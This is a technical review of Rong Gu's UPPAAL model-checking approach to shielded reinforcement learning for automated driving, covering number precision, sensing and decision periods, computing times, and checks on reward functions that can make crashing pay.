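Qa comes first. If it finds too much drift, Gu considers the other three queries unnecessary, because they depend entirely on the integers. Neither a pass nor a failure on them is then reliable. In the car-following example, a stored gap of 16 metres passes the 15-metre test even if the true gap is 14. If the stored gap is 14 metres and the true gap is 16, Qd fails, and the engineer may abandon a scene that has a safe solution.

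The table below follows Gu's advice, except that it assumes Qc includes the memory of past crashes and treats the time limit differently.

| Qa: drift | Qb: safe run | Qc: run to the goal | Qd: shield | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too likely | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Improve the sensing with more decimal places or a shorter sensing period, then repeat Qa |
| Acceptable | No | Yes or no | No, since Qb failed | Shorten the decision period or add actions; if Qb still fails, do not train |
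| Acceptable | Yes | No | Yes or no | Extend the time limit, shorten the decision period or add actions; if Qc still fails, do not train |
| Acceptable | Yes | Yes | No | Shorten the decision period or change the actions, and check what the model allows other traffic to do |
| Acceptable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Train within the shield |

Gu suggests a longer time limit when either Qb or Qc fails. A longer limit can help only with Qc, where the ego vehicle may have been on a safe route and run out of time. It can't help with Qb, because if every run crashes within ten seconds, every run still crashes with a limit of twenty. The same reasoning applies to Qd.

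Adding actions cannot turn a yes into a no in Qb, Qc or Qd, because the controller can ignore them, but it gives UPPAAL more to search. Removing or replacing actions can lose a safe run. Halving the decision period cannot turn a yes into a no either, provided the controller can choose the same action twice in a row, because it can then repeat everything it did before. Changing the period from three time units to two can, because it moves the decisions to different moments and the ego vehicle may no longer be able to brake when it has to.

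When only Qd fails, the engineer can still train an agent, but without a shield. If Front seldom brakes hard in the simulation, the agent may learn to follow at 10 metres and finish thousands of episodes without a crash. The failed query proves that some behaviour of Front leads to a collision with any policy the agent could learn, so a better reward function cannot fix the problem. The engineer has to change the starting gap, the vehicle's actions or the assumptions about other drivers.

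If Qd succeeds, Gu thinks the learning can be made easier. He suggests starting with a long decision period and keeping it if a shield exists, then splitting the drive into smaller problems at the decision points and training on each separately.

A search can also run out of time or memory before it reaches an answer. Unlike a "no" answer, this proves nothing about the scene, so the table has no row for it. For example, if Qb succeeds but Qd does not finish, the engineer knows that a safe run exists but not whether the ego vehicle can enforce one.

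## Setting number precision, sensing period and decision period for a left turn

The four queries assume values for several of the model's settings, including how many decimal places the integers keep, how often the software reads its sensors and how often it chooses an action. Gu (2024) tested precision and the sensing period on a left turn at a junction. He made each one worse, computed a shield and simulated the drive under it. The ego vehicle came closer to the other traffic with the worse settings, but it is less clear that the shield's guarantee failed.

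### One junction, three settings

In the test scene, the ego vehicle enters a junction, turns left and drives to a goal area while another vehicle moves nearby. Gu classes the situation as a collision when the two vehicles are less than a distance TD apart, and as unsafe when they are less than 3·TD apart.

For each setting, he simulated 100 drives under the shield with a query of this form:

`simulate [<=MAXT; 100] {3*TD, Dis(AD,Obs)} under safe`

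AD is the ego vehicle, Obs is the other vehicle, and Dis is the distance between their rectangles. A `simulate` query records values over time rather than returning a verdict, so its result is a graph with one curve for each drive and a straight line at 3·TD.

| Decimal places | Sensing period | Distance to the other vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 time unit | Sometimes below 3·TD |
| Four | 2 time units | Sometimes below 3·TD |
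| Four | 1 time unit | Never below 3·TD |

Gu concluded that one decimal place and a sensing period of two units were both inadequate, and he used four decimal places and a sensing period of one unit in his other experiments. Each graph with a dip has only one poor setting, so either poor setting alone is enough to produce the dips. He did not try two or three decimal places, so using four may make the search larger than necessary.

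A second query was meant to give the probability of an unsafe distance, but its printed condition, Dis(AD,Obs) ≥ 3·TD, tests whether the vehicles are ever far apart. Any drive that starts with them far apart satisfies it, so the sign should presumably be <. Gu reports no result for this query, so the evidence consists of the three graphs. Even after 100 clean runs, the accepted setting could still produce a dip in up to about 3 per cent of drives. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand, at the same 95 per cent confidence, would take about 3,000 clean runs.

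The test also came late in the preparation. Gu presents it as evidence for analysing the model before training, and it did come before training, but each simulation first needed a shield, which is the slow part of the preparation. A shield computed for settings that are then rejected is wasted. Qa needs no shield, and Gu advises running it before the other queries, yet he reports no result from it for this scene. It would be faster to run Qa at each setting, compute a shield only for the setting that passes, and then repeat the simulation under that shield. The simulation is still useful then, because the shield changes which drives can occur.

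### A smaller margin or a broken guarantee?

The shield query forbids collisions, defined as distances below TD, and has no condition about 3·TD. If TD is one metre, a drive that passes the other vehicle at two metres goes below the 3·TD line in the graph without violating anything the shield enforces. A distance below TD would show that the guarantee had failed in the simulated motion. Gu reports a smaller margin but does not say whether any drive came closer than TD, and the graphs have no line at that distance.

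Inaccurate integers could explain the dips only if Dis uses the hybrid clocks, because the graph then shows the simulated motion, including any effect of drift. If Dis uses the integers, the graph shows only how close the shield lets the ego vehicle get according to the software's own record. Gu's interpretation therefore requires the hybrid clocks, but he does not specify them for this query.

Besides drift, another possible cause is the set of available actions. The number of decimal places determines which actions exist, and in a simulation UPPAAL picks among the permitted ones with equal probability. Suppose turning rates range from −0.5 to 0.5. With one decimal place there are 11 choices, and two of them, or 18 per cent, are turns of at least 0.45 in either direction. With four decimal places, only 10 per cent are that sharp. The coarse model therefore turns sharply more often, even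 without rounding error. This cannot explain the dips at the longer sensing period, where the actions have four decimal places, but the shield may permit different actions there.

A direct test would give every setting the same list of actions and measure the distance with the hybrid clocks:

`Pr[<=MAXT](<> Dis(AD,Obs) < TD) under safe`

A single drive that satisfied this condition would prove that the shield does not protect the simulated vehicle. An engineer who wants the larger margin can also build it into the shield by making the query forbid distances below 3·TD. Then errors of up to 2·TD in the stored distance could not cause a collision at the moment of a reading.

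There is little sign that anyone has repeated the experiment. Gu's page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Rong Gu 0002*, last updated in December 2025, lists no later paper by him whose title suggests a replication. This is weak evidence because the page omits the 2024 paper and would not include work by other groups. Gu published the model online and named the version of UPPAAL he used, so anyone repeating the experiment could start from his model.

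### How large the errors can be

Gu gives no values for TD, for the length of a time unit in seconds, or for G, the fraction that sets the number of integration steps. The errors in his scene therefore can't be calculated from the paper, but their likely size can be estimated from ordinary speeds.

A heading error of 0.1 radians, just under six degrees, moves a car about 2 metres sideways over 20 metres of driving (20 · sin(0.1) ≈ 2). A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side. With an error of 0.0001 radians, the shift is two millimetres.

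With one decimal place, a single conversion can introduce an error of 0.1. The function d2i converts a decimal to an integer by dividing it by the scale, which is 0.1 here. In the double-precision arithmetic that most computers use, 0.3 divided by 0.1 gives 2.9999999999999996. If d2i drops the digits after the decimal point, it stores a heading of 0.3 as 2, which represents 0.2. Rounding to the nearest integer would prevent this.

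The errors from dropped digits also accumulate, because every conversion cuts in the same direction. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 metres per second with a heading of 0.8 radians and reads its sensors once a second. It moves 6.967 metres along the x-axis between readings. With one decimal place, sense() stores 6.9, adds another 6.967 to get 13.867, stores 13.8, and so on. After ten readings, the stored position is 0.67 metres behind the true one. With four decimal places, it is 0.67 millimetres behind.

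More decimal places do nothing about integration error, which arises because sense() applies the speed at the end of each step to the whole step. With n steps in a sensing period P and a constant acceleration a, each step adds ½a(P/n)² too much distance, and all of them together add

n · ½a(P/n)² = aP² / (2n)

When the car brakes, a is negative and the stored position falls short of the true one. An error in this direction is dangerous because it makes the stored gap to a car in front too long. In the car-following example, Ego needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second when it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. With a sensing period of one second and four steps per period, the calculation loses 0.625 metres at each reading and gives a stopping distance of 37.5 metres. With a two-second period and the same number of steps per period, it gives 35 metres.

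Using 100 steps instead of four reduces the error for the one-second period from 2.5 to 0.1 metres. All the steps take place within a single call of sense(), so they add computing time but no states to the search.

The sensing period causes a different problem, even if every stored number is exact. Two cars approaching each other at 10 metres per second each have a closing speed of 20 metres per second, so they travel 40 metres relative to each other between readings taken two seconds apart. If both cars are 4.5 metres long and in the same lane, the model can move one through the other between readings. They overlap for 9 metres of that travel, which takes 0.45 seconds. If the readings start at a random moment, the chance that one falls within the overlap is 22.5 per cent with readings two seconds apart and 45 per cent with readings one second apart.

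The collision distance TD lengthens the time during which the model can detect the crash. For cars of lengths L₁ and L₂ with closing speed v, a reading is certain to fall within it if

P ≤ (L₁ + L₂ + 2·TD) / v

With TD at one metre, the sensing period can be up to 0.55 seconds. Collisions in which two cars touch only at the corners may require a shorter period, because the contact can be briefer.

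Rounding can produce a false alarm instead of a false assurance, depending on how the model treats the values it merges. Gu's templates replace a whole range with one number, so if a heading between 0.1 and 0.2 becomes 0.1, the search checks only 0.1. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) describes shields that divide the states into a grid of cells, where an action must be safe for every state in the cell. With a coarse grid, this rule rejects too many actions. In one of the paper's examples, every path circles the origin and never meets an obstacle unless it starts in one, so almost every position is safe. The algorithm still finds no safe cell on the chosen grid, because each cell contains some states that lead into a neighbouring cell already marked as unsafe. An engineer would notice the missing shield immediately, which makes this error easier to catch than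 a badly rounded number that still produces a normal-looking shield.

### Why the two periods pull apart

Halving the sensing period keeps every old reading and adds a new one between each pair. If the positions at the old readings stay the same, this can only rule out plans, because every earlier collision remains and a plan that looked safe may collide at a new reading. A scene can therefore pass Qb or Qd with a long sensing period and fail with a short one, in which case the failure is the more trustworthy result.

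In practice, the positions do change a little, and with low precision they can change a lot. Suppose the ego vehicle turns at 0.1 radians per second and the model keeps one decimal place. With a reading every second, the heading grows by 0.1 each time. With a reading every half second, it should grow by 0.05, but if the conversion drops the second decimal, the stored heading never changes. After ten seconds the car has turned by one radian, or 57 degrees, but in the model it is still going straight. Shortening the sensing period may therefore require more decimal places.

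Halving the decision period, by contrast, enlarges the set of plans. Every old plan remains available, and the controller gains new ones that change action halfway through an old period. This also makes the search larger, because it squares the number of action sequences. With five actions over ten time units, shortening the period from one unit to half a unit raises the number from about 9.8 million to about 95 trillion. These figures overstate the work, because UPPAAL does not search each sequence separately if several lead to the same state, but the work still increases.

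The car-following example shows how long a decision period can be. Ego needs a gap of 15 metres if it can react at once, plus the distance it covers before its next decision. At 20 metres per second and with a decision period of D seconds, holding speed is therefore safe only if

gap ≥ 15 + 20D

The shield applies this rule at every decision. It lets Ego hold its speed only if Ego is at least 55 metres behind Front when D is two seconds, or 20 metres when D is a quarter of a second. Between 15 metres and that minimum, Ego can still avoid a crash, but only by braking immediately. A longer decision period therefore makes Ego drive more cautiously, even with a shield.

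Sensing errors tighten the limit. If the stored gap may be e metres too long, a stored gap of g metres allows a decision period of at most

D = (g − 15 − e) / 20

With a stored gap of 30 metres and no error, the decision period D can be 0.75 seconds, but an error of 5 metres reduces it to 0.5 seconds. Over ten seconds, this raises the number of complete decision periods from 13 to 20 and, with five actions, multiplies the number of sequences by 5⁷, or about 78,000. Reducing the error in the stored numbers first is usually better, because extra integration steps take much less computation than extra decisions.

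A delay in the sensor data has a similar effect to a longer decision period. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes shields for a car that receives information about another car after a delay of some multiple of half a second. As the delay grew, the shield intervened earlier and for longer, because it had to allow for the worst thing the other car might have done during the delay. Computing the shields took between 1.5 and 167 seconds.

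The decision period also affects how well the agent learns. Gu warns that with a very short period, the agent may spend too much time learning trivial behaviour. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) explains that frequent decisions limit the damage from any single bad one, but make it harder to work out which ones earned the reward because each episode contains more of them. When the rate was reduced from 31.25 to 7.8 decisions a second in the paper's experiments, the paper's method kept most of its performance, while the competing controllers lost more.

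In other work, the agent decides even less often. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains a driving policy in a simulator that advances ten times a second, but repeats each action for ten steps, so the agent decides once a second. The car then moves further between decisions, and the agent sees a wider range of situations. *TARC* (2025) lets the policy choose how long to repeat an action. On a small remote-controlled car that had to drift and park, three versions settled at 4, 7.5 and 10 decisions a second, depending on how many repetitions they allowed, and the reward stayed high.

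These results don't give a decision period for Gu's junction, since they concern other tasks and use no shield from UPPAAL, but they suggest that the shortest period the computer can handle is a poor default. A shield may also fail if the decision period changes after training, as it does in *DriveMLP*, whose policy decides once a second in training and ten times a second in the final evaluation. A shield computed for one-second decisions assumes that the car carries out each action for a full second. If the agent can change its action after a tenth of a second, it may reach states that the search never examined, so the engineer has to recompute the shield for the period that the car will use.

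### Sensor errors in an overtaking study

Three years before Gu's experiment, Pagojus, Miller and colleagues (2021) had seen the effect of starting a correct search from wrong data. In *Simulation and Model Checking for Close to Real-time Overtaking Planning*, they used the model checker Spin to plan overtaking on a straight country road with oncoming traffic. For each plan, they gave Spin the positions of nearby vehicles and the claim that the car could never complete an overtake. If the claim was false, the counterexample was an overtake that was safe in the model, and the simulated car carried it out.

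Pagojus and colleagues ran the simulation twelve times, each time until it failed. The car covered 525 kilometres and overtook 2,672 vehicles in total. Spin or a fallback model always produced a plan, so no failure came from a search without a result. Eleven failures came from the sensors and one from the steering. In six cases the sensors reported a gap between two vehicles where there was none. In three they reported an extra vehicle, which left the car with no apparent space to return to its lane, and in two they placed two vehicles in the same section of road. Pagojus and colleagues traced the sensor errors to the way the simulation software implements its laser range finder, so these counts do not indicate how often real sensors fail.

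Coarse numbers also caused a problem in this study. The model divided the road into sections 21 metres long, the distance a car covers in three seconds at 25.2 kilometres per hour. An oncoming car could be at either end of its section, so the time available for overtaking could vary by up to three seconds. Pagojus and colleagues therefore forbade the car from entering the sections directly in front of and behind the oncoming vehicle.

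This extra margin removed some plans that looked safe but were not, but it also removed good ones. Sometimes the car had passed one vehicle and could not get past the next, but still had room to brake and return to its lane. The margin ruled out that manoeuvre, which would have made a crash inevitable. The fallback model dropped the margin for such emergencies. Shorter sections would have reduced the need for it, and related studies used sections of 5 metres. The sensors covered up to 357 metres ahead, which is 17 sections at 21 metres but about 71 at 5 metres, and Pagojus and colleagues expected the larger search to be too slow for planning while driving.

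A precision test like Gu's would address the coarse road sections. It would not have caught the errors behind the eleven crashes, because sense() never receives a false gap or an extra vehicle. A shield protects against such errors only if the timed game includes them among the environment's moves.

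## Computing time and learning effect: checks and shields on the same road scenes

Gu ran Qb, Qc and Qd on the same model of the left turn, with four decimal places and a sensing period of one unit, on a MacBook Pro with an M2 Pro chip and 16 GB of memory. The checks Qb and Qc together took under 3 seconds. Qd, the search for a shield, took 34.8 seconds, more than ten times as long.

Gu treats those 3 seconds as the time the pre-training check takes, but they exclude Qa, the estimate of drift, for which he reports no time. At UPPAAL's default precision, Qa needs between 36 and 411 simulated runs. Learning on the same scene took 0.6 to 0.8 seconds per episode. If a run of Qa takes about as long as a learning episode, the query would take about 22 seconds to five and a half minutes. It probably takes less, because Qa has no learned values to update, but it could still take longer than the shield.

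### Ten short scenes

Gu and colleagues had already used an M2 laptop to time Qb, the shield, and learning within the shield on the ten scenes they converted. To keep the models small, they started the ego vehicle close to its goal and made each model reset at time ten. The last column below is the shield time divided by the existence check time.

| Scene | Existence check (s) | Shield (s) | Learning within the shield (s) | Shield ÷ check |
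|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.186 | 28.928 | 24.628 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 2.264 | 5.090 | 34.8 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.315 | 1.337 | 78.8 |
| 4 | 0.111 | 3.473 | 8.132 | 31.3 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.142 | 13.842 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.335 | 14.364 | 21.796 | 42.9 |
| 7 | 0.179 | 12.024 | 12.667 | 67.2 |
| 8 | 0.127 | 0.055 | 6.523 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.124 | 0.054 | 6.444 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.359 | 0.154 | 15.362 | 0.43 |

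The shield took 9 to 79 times as long as the existence check in six scenes, but it was about 2.3 times as fast in scenes 5, 8, 9 and 10. Scene 1 took longest in every column. Gu and colleagues attribute this to two moving vehicles close to the ego vehicle, whereas in the other scenes the traffic is far away by the time the ego vehicle nears its goal.

Over all ten scenes, the existence checks took 4.8 seconds, the shields 61.8 and the learning 115.8. The checks saved no time, because all ten succeeded and Gu and colleagues still computed every shield.

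Whether to run the check first depends on how many scenes are hopeless. Let E be the time for the existence check, S the time for the shield, and p the share of scenes with no safe run. An engineer who goes straight to the shield spends S per scene. One who checks first spends E on every scene and S only on those that pass:

E + (1 − p) · S

This is less than S when p is greater than E/S. With the totals for the ten scenes, E/S is 4.8/61.8, so the check saves time overall if more than about 8 per cent of scenes have no safe run. For the left turn the threshold is about 9 per cent. An engineer who intends to train without a shield could waste more time by skipping the check, because nothing else would stop the training. The slowest training run on the left turn took 310.8 seconds, which lowers the threshold to about 1 per cent.

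These thresholds assume that a check takes as long to return "no" as "yes", but neither study timed a check that returned "no". The left turn has a shield, so its existence check must have succeeded too.

### Why a "no" can take longer than a "yes"

According to UPPAAL's documentation, the search for Qc can stop at the first state that satisfies the condition, but it must explore the entire state space before answering "no". For Qb, the search must find a whole safe run to answer "yes". A "no" proves that every run eventually collides or leaves the road, so the search must follow every run that starts safely until that run fails.

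How long that proof takes depends on how soon the crashes come. Suppose the ego vehicle chooses one of five actions every second, while the other traffic follows a fixed path. If every run crashes within two seconds, UPPAAL has at most 25 sequences of actions to rule out. If some runs survive for eight seconds, it may have 390,625. The check is therefore quickest for scenes that already look hopeless at a glance.

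UPPAAL searches for a shield using a method for timed games that goes back to a 2005 algorithm by Cassez, David and colleagues, in *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games*. The algorithm explores forward from the initial state. Whenever it finds a state from which a player can force the game to a target, it passes that result back to the preceding states. It stops as soon as the result reaches the initial state.

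Cassez and colleagues solve a safety game by swapping the players' roles. The collision becomes the target, and the algorithm checks whether the environment can force it. If the environment can, no shield exists, so the answer to Qd is "no" and the search may end early. If it cannot, the answer is "yes", but the algorithm has to empty its list of unexplored moves before it can conclude that the ego vehicle is safe.

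In a hopeless scene, Qd could even fail sooner than Qb. For both queries, the model checker has to consider every action of the ego vehicle. For Qb it must also rule out every behaviour of the traffic, while for Qd it needs to find only one harmful response to each action. With five actions, three possible traffic moves and four decisions, it may have to examine 15⁴ = 50,625 combinations for Qb but only 5⁴ = 625 for Qd. This advantage disappears if the traffic follows a fixed path, as in Gu's templates.

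The way a solver is programmed can affect computing time more than the logic does. Behrmann, Cougnard and colleagues, in *Uppaal-Tiga*, timed winnable and unwinnable versions of a game in which the controller runs a factory cell that processes metal plates. With six plates, their first prototype needed 12 seconds for the winnable version and 235 seconds for the unwinnable one. After they rewrote the program, it needed 0.05 and 0.04 seconds. A difference between winnable and unwinnable games measured on one release of UPPAAL may therefore not appear in the next.

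*Uppaal-Tiga* also recommends checking whether a winning strategy exists before extracting one, because extraction is demanding. For driving, that query is Qd without the part that stores the result. It would fit between Qb and Qd, and the engineer could postpone writing out the shield. Gu's studies did not time this query separately.

In four scenes, computing the shield was quicker than checking Qb, by at most 0.2 seconds. Gu and colleagues do not explain why, but the algorithm limits the possible reasons. The search for a shield has to explore all the safe states that the ego vehicle can reach, and checking Qb cannot require more states than that. The extra time must come from more work per state or from repeated visits. One possible cause is that checking Qb means looking for a run that can go on forever, so UPPAAL has to recognise when a run has returned to an earlier state.

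An engineer could easily measure how long a "no" answer takes by putting a parked lorry on a one-lane road, 30 metres in front of a car that needs 40 metres to stop, and running both queries. Moving the lorry further away, and raising the car's speed so that it still can't stop in time, would show how computing time grows as the crash comes later.

### Longer drives

All these scenes end after ten time units. To test longer drives, Gu and colleagues raised the maximum number of time steps in scene 2 and moved the start further from the goal. The time to compute a shield grew exponentially with the number of steps, while the time to learn within a finished shield grew linearly.

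As an illustration, if the time to compute the shield doubled with every two extra steps, Scene 2's shield would go from 2.3 seconds at ten steps to just over 70 seconds at 20 and about 39 minutes at 30. Learning within the shield would grow only linearly, from 5 seconds at ten steps to about 15 at 30. But it cannot start until the shield has been computed, so the total time would still grow exponentially.

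Splitting the drive into shorter segments, each with its own shield, would greatly reduce computing time. Under the same assumption, three shields of ten steps each take about 7 seconds in total. Gu and colleagues suggest this approach but leave it to future work, because it requires a guarantee that each shield leaves the ego vehicle at a position and speed from which the next can keep it safe.

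The scaling test did not include the existence check, though a quick check would be most useful on longer drives. A successful check might scale well, since a safe run of 30 steps is only three times as long as one of ten. The time needed for a failed check could grow as fast as the time needed to compute the shield. Gu expects the check to be even more valuable when the shield takes too long to compute. That is plausible, but the check was not timed on such drives.

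Gu and colleagues also tried checking a policy after training. This check is exhaustive too, but it has much less to search, because a learned policy picks one action in each state and only the traffic's behavior can vary. If the traffic is also fixed, there is only one run to check.

On the longer drives, the final round of learning without a shield took less time than computing a shield, but that time excludes any failed rounds before it. Gu and colleagues also warn that learning may do worse than exhaustive search when the distance is long and the vehicle has few actions to choose from. A likely reason is that an agent choosing at random rarely reaches a distant goal and receives the reward for arriving, while having few actions keeps the search manageable.

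### Twenty episodes or five hundred

Gu then used the left turn to measure how a shield affects learning. He trained agents by Q-learning with and without the shield, and with two kinds of reward, a weighted formula and his reward automaton. The table adds the time for the shield to the time for learning.

| Setup | Episodes | Shield (s) | Learning (s) | Total (s) | Safe in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
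| Shield and reward automaton | 20 | 34.8 | 15.1 | 49.9 | Yes, during and after learning |
| Shield and reward formula | 20 | 34.8 | 16.0 | 50.8 | Yes, during and after learning |
| Reward automaton alone | 20 | none | 15.1 | 15.1 | Only if a later check proves it |
| Reward formula alone | 500 | none | 310.8 | 310.8 | Only if a later check proves it |

For an agent that learns from the formula, the shield cut learning time by a factor of 19, or by a factor of 6 if the time to compute the shield is included. Each episode took longer with the shield (0.8 seconds instead of 0.62), so the whole gain came from needing fewer episodes.

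A shield can have this effect because the agent no longer has to crash to learn which actions are bad. If two of five actions are safe at each of five decisions, the shield reduces 3,125 possible sequences to 32. Gu likewise attributes the effect to the shield restricting the part of the model the agent has to explore. He adds that the formula guides exploration less efficiently than the automaton.

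With the automaton, the agent needed 20 episodes with or without the shield, and computing the shield more than tripled the total time. The only benefit of the 34.8 seconds spent on the shield was therefore the safety guarantee. In a simulator, where crashes during training do no damage, it may be faster to train with the automaton alone and check the finished policy. On a real vehicle, a check after training would not prevent crashes while the agent is learning.

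Gu specifies two such checks for the policies trained without a shield:

`A[] !collide() && !offroad() under reach`

`A<> goal() under reach`

Here `reach` is the learned policy. The first query checks whether it is always safe, and the second checks whether it always arrives. He reports neither the results of these queries nor how long they took, so the totals of 15.1 and 310.8 seconds cover learning only, and they may belong to policies that would have failed the checks. Any failed rounds would add to these totals. For example, if an engineer had first tried 100 and then 200 episodes with the formula, those two rounds would have taken another three minutes.

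Gu and colleagues point out that a policy learned within a shield can still miss the goal, so the shielded policies also need the second query.

The episode counts are hard to interpret. Three setups used exactly 20 episodes and the fourth exactly 500, which suggests that Gu chose the numbers in advance rather than measuring when each agent stopped improving. The shielded agents might have needed only ten episodes, and the agent with the formula alone only 300. Gu also reports no measure of how well the four policies drove, such as the time they took to reach the goal, so it is unclear whether 20 episodes with a shield produced as good a driver as 500 without one.

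Episodes with the shield aim for the goal area, while those without it continue until the time limit, so the shield is not the only difference between the rows. The two setups without a shield share the same learning query and therefore allow a cleaner comparison of the rewards. Learning used 20 episodes with the automaton and 500 with the formula.

Even that comparison leaves out the work of choosing the formula's weights. Gu chose them by watching the automaton and running queries on it, and without this help the formula would presumably have taken longer to get right. The queries took less than 20 seconds, but he does not make clear whether that is for each of the four or for all of them together. If it is for each, Qb, Qc, the shield, the reward queries and learning with both aids take at most 133 seconds in total. That is still less than half the time for the formula alone, before adding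 Qa.

Gu does not report repeating any of these measurements. Q-learning explores at random, so a second run could take a different number of episodes, and the difference between 15.1 and 16.0 seconds means little. A gap as wide as 20 versus 500 is less likely to be due to chance, but it comes from a single junction.

He also writes that the new templates perform better than the first version of CommonUppRoad, but the published times do not establish this. The slowest shield among the ten earlier scenes took 28.9 seconds, compared with 34.8 seconds for the left turn, and the two studies used different models and different chips. The new model offers a much finer choice of actions, so a similar time may well be an improvement, but confirming that would require running both versions on the same scene.

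There is little sign that anyone has repeated these measurements or the test of precision and sensing periods. Repeating these measurements with a newer tool, *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), could be more informative because it passes its shields for hybrid dynamics directly to UPPAAL's learning engine. An engineer might be able to use it to shield the left turn without Gu's integer copy of the vehicle's state, and compare the computing time and number of episodes with Gu's.

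## Checking the reward function before training

Gu's agent learned in 20 episodes with the reward automaton and in 500 with the formula, but an agent can also learn the wrong behaviour quickly if the reward favours it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found no automatic method for validating the reward functions used in automated driving. Gu proposes model checking as a step towards one. The reward becomes part of the model, along with the vehicle and the road, and UPPAAL searches the whole model for errors.

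### When crashing pays

Suppose a lorry permanently blocks the only road to the goal. The ego vehicle receives a penalty w for every step it waits and a penalty C for a collision, which ends the episode. With discount factor γ, waiting forever costs

w + γw + γ²w + … = w / (1 − γ)

Crashing is therefore better whenever C is below w/(1 − γ). With w = 1 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 100. The threshold is the same if the lorry is still some steps away, because the agent receives the same penalties over those steps whether or not it then crashes.

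A time limit lowers the threshold, since the agent can wait for at most N steps, for a total discounted penalty of w(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ). For 40 steps that is about 33, so a collision penalty of 50 is enough. If the engineer then halves the decision period without changing the other numbers, the same drive has 80 steps, the total waiting penalty rises to about 55, and the agent does better by crashing than by waiting.

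Published reward functions contain errors of this kind. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher total. The paper also calculates the number of crashes per kilometre above which each function favours staying parked. The lowest was about 2,000 times the paper's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

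All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it drive and changed the numbers. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) still sets its reward weights by "empirical fine-tuning".

### Gu's reward automaton

Gu ranks safety above progress and progress above comfort. His automaton keeps a running total for each, called sa, pr and co, and has four states:

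- In S1, the car is driving normally and all three totals rise at a rate of one.
- In S2, it is accelerating or turning too hard, and the comfort total falls.
- In S3, it is failing to get closer to the goal, and the progress total falls.
- In S4, it is too close to an obstacle. The safety total falls and the other two stay where they are.

Freezing progress and comfort in S4 matters because, if they kept rising while safety fell at a rate of one, a tailgating agent would still gain one point per time unit overall.

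S4 also has a loop for collisions, which divides the safety total by a large number such as 100. Gu bases this on a recommendation by Abouelazm and colleagues to combine a continuous penalty for risky driving with a separate one for collisions.

Three of his four queries check that the automaton, RA, is in the right state:

Qe: `A[] !safe imply RA.S4`

Qf: `A[] !prog && safe imply RA.S3`

Qg: `A[] !comf && prog && safe imply RA.S2`

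Qe would reveal a missing route into S4. If the designer forgot the edge from S2 to S4, a car that turned sharply and then came too close to another car would lose comfort reward instead of safety reward. Qf would reveal that comfort had taken precedence over progress, for example if a car swerving away from the goal ended up in S2. Qg would reveal harsh driving that goes unpunished while the car is safe and making progress.

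These queries can't find a mistake in the definitions they use. In Qg, comf is true if the acceleration is below a share of its maximum, such as 80 per cent, and the turning rate is below a similar limit. Neither printed condition takes an absolute value, so if the maximum is 5 metres per second squared and the limit is 4, braking at −5 counts as comfortable. In Qf, prog compares straight-line distances to the goal, so a car correctly following a road that bends away from the goal loses reward. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend measuring distance along the route. A car that stands still also fails the prog condition, so waiting behind the blocked lorry is penalised here too.

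None of the three queries checks that the car returns to S1 when it is driving well. An automaton that stayed in S2 after a single sharp turn could pass them all. The missing query is `A[] safe && prog && comf imply RA.S1`.

### Can good driving pay for bad driving?

The last query concerns the size of the rewards:

Qh: `A[] RA.S4 imply w1*iSa + w2*iCo + w3*iPr <= 0`

The weights w1 to w3 set the importance of each objective, and iSa, iCo and iPr are integer copies of the totals, used in the symbolic search. Qh requires the weighted sum to be zero or less whenever the car is too close to an obstacle, so that other rewards cannot make up for unsafe driving.

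If the car drives well for ten time units, each total reaches 10. If it then gets too close to another vehicle and enters S4, and the automaton doesn't reset the totals, the sum is 30 with equal weights and Qh fails. No choice of positive weights can fix this, because all three totals are positive, and raising the safety weight makes the sum larger. The designer has to change the automaton, for example by setting the totals to zero at the start of each unsafe situation.

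Dividing the safety total by 100 when the car crashes causes a worse problem. A total of 50 drops to 0.5, a loss of 49.5, but a total of −50 rises to −0.5, so the agent gains 49.5 points by crashing. A negative total is quite possible, since a car normally gets too close before it collides. Ten time units of good driving followed by 60 of tailgating would produce −50, if the total falls as fast as it rises.

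Qh could detect this. In the same example, progress and comfort are still at 10 each, so the sum is −30 before the crash and 19.5 after it. But a designer who responded by adjusting the weights could increase the gain from crashing. With the safety weight at 40, the sum after the crash is zero, as Qh requires, but the gain has grown from 49.5 to 1,980 points.

Subtracting a fixed amount avoids the problem, because a crash then always lowers the total. Multiplying or dividing works only if the reward can't be negative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes *CaRL*, which mainly rewards the share of the route completed and, after an infraction, either ends the episode or multiplies the reward by a penalty factor. The designer could test the repair in Gu's automaton with `A[] hit imply iSa < before`, where "hit" is true only at the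 moment of a collision and "before" holds the previous safety total.

Gu notes that the collision loop is unnecessary with a shield. The error could therefore affect only the agent he trained with the automaton alone.

### From the automaton to the weights

The ordinary reward function in Gu's experiment was

rf = 10 · safe + (5 + 100 · goal) · prog + comf

Each name equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. By querying the automaton, Gu found where his earlier weights broke the order of priorities, for instance when accumulated progress outweighed the penalty for unsafe situations. He doesn't give those weights or the counterexamples, so it is unclear how much each query contributed.

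Away from the goal, the final weights put safety first, then progress, then comfort at each decision. Safety is worth 10, more than progress (5) and comfort (1) together. But the bonus of 100 for reaching the goal can override this order. Suppose the ego vehicle can reach the goal in n decisions only by driving too close to another car all the way. It earns 6 points per decision plus the bonus, or 6n + 100, while waiting safely for n decisions earns 11n. Without discounting, the unsafe drive scores higher if it takes fewer than 20 decisions. The formula also has no separate term for a collision, so hitting a car lowers the reward no more than passing too close to it.

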